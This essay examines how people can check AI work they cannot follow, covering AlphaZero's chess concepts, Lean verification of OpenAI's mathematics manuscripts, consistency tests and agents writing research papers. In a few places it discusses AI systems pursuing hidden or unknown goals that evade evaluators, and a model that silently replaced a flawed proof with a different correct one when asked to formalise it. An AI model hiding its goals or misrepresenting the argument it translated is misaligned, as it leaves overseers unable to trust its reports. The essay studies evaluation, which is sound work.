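Still, variation between identical runs is better evidence of incoherence than an observer's puzzlement is. A system with a steady hidden goal would usually give the same answer to the same question if the answer mattered to that goal. Such a goal could explain the variation only if several answers served it equally well. It is hard to think of a plausible goal like that for a model answering a multiple-choice chemistry question.

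Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they need a well-defined target, such as a correct answer or a set of software tests, and that this limits what they can conclude about hidden goals. Researchers who suspected such a goal could record other outcomes and check whether one stayed constant while the answers varied, but they would need to be able to record the right one.

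## Whether people can check competence they cannot follow

Participants in the chatbot experiments could usually understand a right answer once they saw it. Experts now have to judge AI work that they cannot follow, including a mathematical proof of more than a thousand pages. They can try to learn the system's method, check the result without learning the method, or look for answers that contradict each other.

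### Learning from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became better than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; published in *PNAS* in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested whether leading players could learn anything new from it.

A program may play better than people without having any idea that it could pass on. It might win only because it examines far more continuations than a person can. Schut and colleagues therefore looked for ideas that human players lacked, and for familiar ideas that AlphaZero combined in new ways. They went about it as follows:

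1. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, so that a chess position can have more or less of it.
2. For each concept, they set conditions that the direction had to meet. Many directions might meet them, so they chose the one whose numbers had the smallest total size, which tends to leave out irrelevant information. If (3, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 1) both met the conditions, for example, they would choose the first, because its total is 3 and not 5.
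3. They used both the network and the tree of continuations that AlphaZero examines before it moves. This let them find concepts that explain a plan of several moves as well as features of a single position.
4. They tried to teach each concept to another AI agent that did not have it, and kept the concepts that helped the agent with a task.
5. They also required each concept to contain information that was present in the network's representations of AlphaZero's games but missing from those of human games.
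6. They found positions that showed the remaining concepts clearly, and turned them into puzzles.

In one such position, most players would capture on h5 with a rook and keep playing on the kingside. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to c1 to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board.

Four of the world's top grandmasters tried the puzzles and then saw which moves AlphaZero had chosen. Afterwards, all four were better at finding its moves, and their comments suggested that they understood its plans. But the study had only four players, and some of their improvement may have come from practice with this kind of puzzle. The grandmasters also never saw the concepts that the other AI agent had failed to learn. The study shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts, but it doesn't show how many they could not learn, so it can't establish whether AlphaZero has any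 of the xeno-representations that Pierucci and colleagues describe.

Schut and colleagues measured agreement with AlphaZero, so a player who learned to copy one of its mistakes would have gained a point. This hardly matters in chess, because AlphaZero's results show how strong it is. But doctors who learned to agree with a system that recommends treatments would need evidence from patients before they could say their decisions had improved.

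### What a proof checker certifies

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, all produced by an unreleased model, on 372 open problems in mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42 per cent of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

A formal proof breaks an argument into steps so basic that a computer can check each one, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains. Anyone who trusts the checking program can accept the conclusion without following the argument or trusting the system that wrote it. The check gives the same result whether or not anyone likes the proof or has seen its method before.

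People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but the translation into Lean has "odd numbers" where it should have "primes". The altered statement is true and very easy to prove, since any even number above 2 is 1 plus an odd number. Lean would accept the proof, even though it would show nothing about primes.

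Most readers would notice that slip, but a statement may depend on definitions spread over many files. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Some statements are much easier to check. One manuscript claims that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The paper is 199 pages long, but its formal statement takes nine lines and uses the definition of the function in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. A mathematician can read those nine lines and let a computer check the proof.

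Five physicists did something similar with a much longer proof. In late October, OpenAI announced that a model had solved the first part of a famous problem by proving that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the physicists, whom OpenAI had brought together, checked that about a million lines of Lean corresponded to the problem. On 10 November they said they were satisfied, though "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. They had good grounds for judging that the model could solve the problem even though they could not fully follow how. They did not publish the written proof, but they published the Lean code, so other people can repeat the check.

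### When the written proof differs

A formal proof confirms a written proof only if both use the same argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example using the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of this, which factorises the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This factorisation is wrong because at x = 0 it equals −1, while the polynomial equals 1. When they asked Astra to write this argument in Lean, it returned a proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted that proof, so a careless user might have concluded that the original argument was right.

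Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in a proof OpenAI published in September about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One estimate in the written paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest formal version requires five. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI responded that its models might have come up with two distinct proofs.

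Either proof would show that the system can solve the problem. The mismatch matters more to mathematicians who want to learn from the paper or use one of its intermediate results. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithfully translating every possible mathematical text is harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. But that theorem covers the most ambiguous texts, so it gives little reason to doubt nine clear lines about the zeta function.

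### What mathematicians have found

People still need to read the manuscripts that lack formal proofs. Within a day of the release, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said it found the problems in an internal audit, whereas Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits experts with finding the sign error. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

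Some of the papers are very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times article, nobody had yet verified OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry. The summary reports that the number theorist Dongryul Kim found the result removed technical complications from his own work, but he did not know whether anybody understood the proof.

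Mathematicians also miss errors in work by people. The company Axiom Math recently used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof covers tens of thousands of pages. It reported 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers. Rejecting AI manuscripts for errors of this kind alone would be anthropofabulation, because it would hold AI to a standard that published human work does not meet.

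A flawless proof shows that a system solved one problem, but evaluators also need to know how often it fails. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems. OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 it published, which is about 234 problems, or 6 per cent of those attempted. Sutherland wants the company to publish the failures too, because they might show whether the model struggles with the problems mathematicians find hardest or with some other kind.

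Lean cannot show whether a theorem is worth proving. Kevin Buzzard, an expert on formal proofs at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found only seven relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The physicist Edward Witten called the Yang–Mills proof a "very important milestone" but thought it unlikely to change how physicists work.

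An irrelevant theorem may take as much skill to prove as a relevant one. If people chose the problems, mathematicians' lack of interest in the results is not evidence against the model's ability. But the questions are so specific that several mathematicians suspect the model chose some of them. If it did, and its task included finding problems that mathematicians care about, Buzzard's verdict on the 30 manuscripts is evidence of how well it chose.

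### Answers that cannot all be right

Many tasks have no equivalent of Lean. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) suggests looking for sets of answers that together break a rule people understand. People may then be able to tell that at least one answer is wrong, even if they cannot tell which is right.

Fluri and colleagues found that a chess engine gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions. Suppose an engine gives White an 80 per cent chance of winning in one position and a 30 per cent chance in its mirror image, with left and right swapped. If neither side can still castle, the rules work the same way in both positions, so White's true chance must be the same in both, and at least one estimate must be wrong by 25 points or more. A beginner can work this out without knowing the best move in either position.

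GPT-4 failed similarly when it forecast that sports records would improve and later get worse. In a third test, an AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's record. This case is less clear, because the rule that an extra felony should never help a defendant comes from people's views about justice, not logic.

These results are dated because GPT-4 is several generations old, but researchers can apply the same idea to newer systems. Hägele and colleagues ran a related test on models from 2025, repeating the same question to measure incoherence. Bastounis and colleagues ran another by comparing the written Navier–Stokes proof with its Lean version. They asked GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies in one part of the proof, and in less than four minutes it pointed out that the two versions required different numbers of derivatives. People may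 need an AI system's help to find a contradiction in a very long proof, but they can then check the contradiction themselves.

Passing these tests is weak evidence of competence. An engine that gave White a 50 per cent chance in every position would be consistent but useless to a chess player. Failing a test proves that the system has made a mistake, but a chess engine may evaluate a few positions inconsistently and still beat every grandmaster. Fluri and colleagues found such mistakes regardless of how well a system performed.

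### Research without an answer key

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied work that is much harder to check. They took research questions from two unpublished papers about AI and gave each to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and a $3,000 budget for model use. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as if it were a submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

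The first question was whether researchers can break down a language model's personality into traits and control them by changing its weights. The second was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model that makes predictions from tables becomes less accurate on new data.

| Criterion | Paper on personality traits | Paper on the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
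| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

Some of the reviewers' reasons concerned correctness. The agent working on the alarm tried several signals from inside the prediction model, found none better than existing methods, and concluded that no such signal could be better. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this conclusion "a huge leap". Anyone can see the mistake, whether or not they care about alarms, because six failures do not show that a seventh attempt would fail. David Africa, who reviewed the other paper, thought that one of the paper's measures might be circular and that the agent seemed to have hand-picked the traits.

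Other reasons concerned the papers' worth. The reviewers thought both papers were of limited interest, and Nguyen objected that the paper on the alarm largely repeated earlier work. A paper can have these faults even if everything in it is true. Both reviewers also complained about the writing. Bad writing directly lowers a paper's worth and makes its correctness harder to check.

One result shows how the two kinds of reason can overlap. The second agent's alarm scored 0.76 on artificial data, beating two existing methods, but 0.60 on real data, where guessing would score 0.5. Both figures may be correct, but a reader who expected the alarm to score 0.76 on real data would be mistaken. Whether 0.60 is good enough depends on what someone wants the alarm for.

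Rerunning the agents' code would probably not have revealed the main problems. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results, and the code could reproduce every result in the papers. The agents also did nearly all the engineering without help. They made most of their mistakes in choosing experiments and drawing conclusions from them, and it took experts in the subject to judge how much these mistakes mattered.

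The reviewers may have been unfair. They knew that AI agents had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions, so they might have marked down unfamiliar approaches. But the agents' first ideas resembled the reviewers' own, and several AI reviewing tools raised many of the same objections. Both facts are some evidence that the reviews were fair, although the tools were given no good papers and might have objected to those too. A better test would mix the agents' papers with papers by people and hide who wrote each one.

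People also disagree about the worth of the same work. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. That much disagreement makes a narrow rejection hard to interpret, but neither of these rejections was narrow.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on the alarm with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same faults. The experiments did not use the model that produced OpenAI's manuscripts, so some of the difference between these results and the manuscripts may come from the models and not from the kind of work. The results therefore don't establish that AI systems can prove theorems but lack the judgement for open-ended research.

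### What a judge must know about the goal

| Method | Unshared goal | Unknown goal | Inexpressible goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning how the system works | Possible | Possible, and may reveal the goal | Only if the judge can acquire the missing concept |
| Verifying the result | Possible | Only for goals the judge thinks of | Nobody can confirm that the check fits the goal |
| Testing for consistency | Possible | Finds variation, which may serve the goal | May make skill look like inconsistency |

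People can use any of these methods to check work they disapprove of. For example, a mathematician who thinks a theorem is pointless can still use Lean to check its proof.

If the goal is unknown, learning is more useful than verification. The grandmasters knew that AlphaZero was trying to win. If they had not known, they could still have learned to predict its moves, and they would probably have worked out its goal by seeing where its plans led. Lean cannot check anything until someone supplies a statement. A consistency test can begin without a known goal, but its results may mislead. A forecasting system whose hidden goal was to keep gamblers guessing, for example, might do this very well by contradicting itself.

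When people cannot express a system's goal, they may learn very little even from a successful check. The proof checker Lean would accept a valid proof of a statement that nobody could understand. People would then know that the system had proved that exact statement, but not whether it had set out to prove it, or whether the theorem was profound or trivial.

Consistency tests could do more harm, because they require the judge to know which situations are equivalent. The observer who sees only whether a state is odd or even would treat states 1 and 3 as the same situation. If a system left state 3 but stayed in state 1, as its goal required, this observer would think it was inconsistent.
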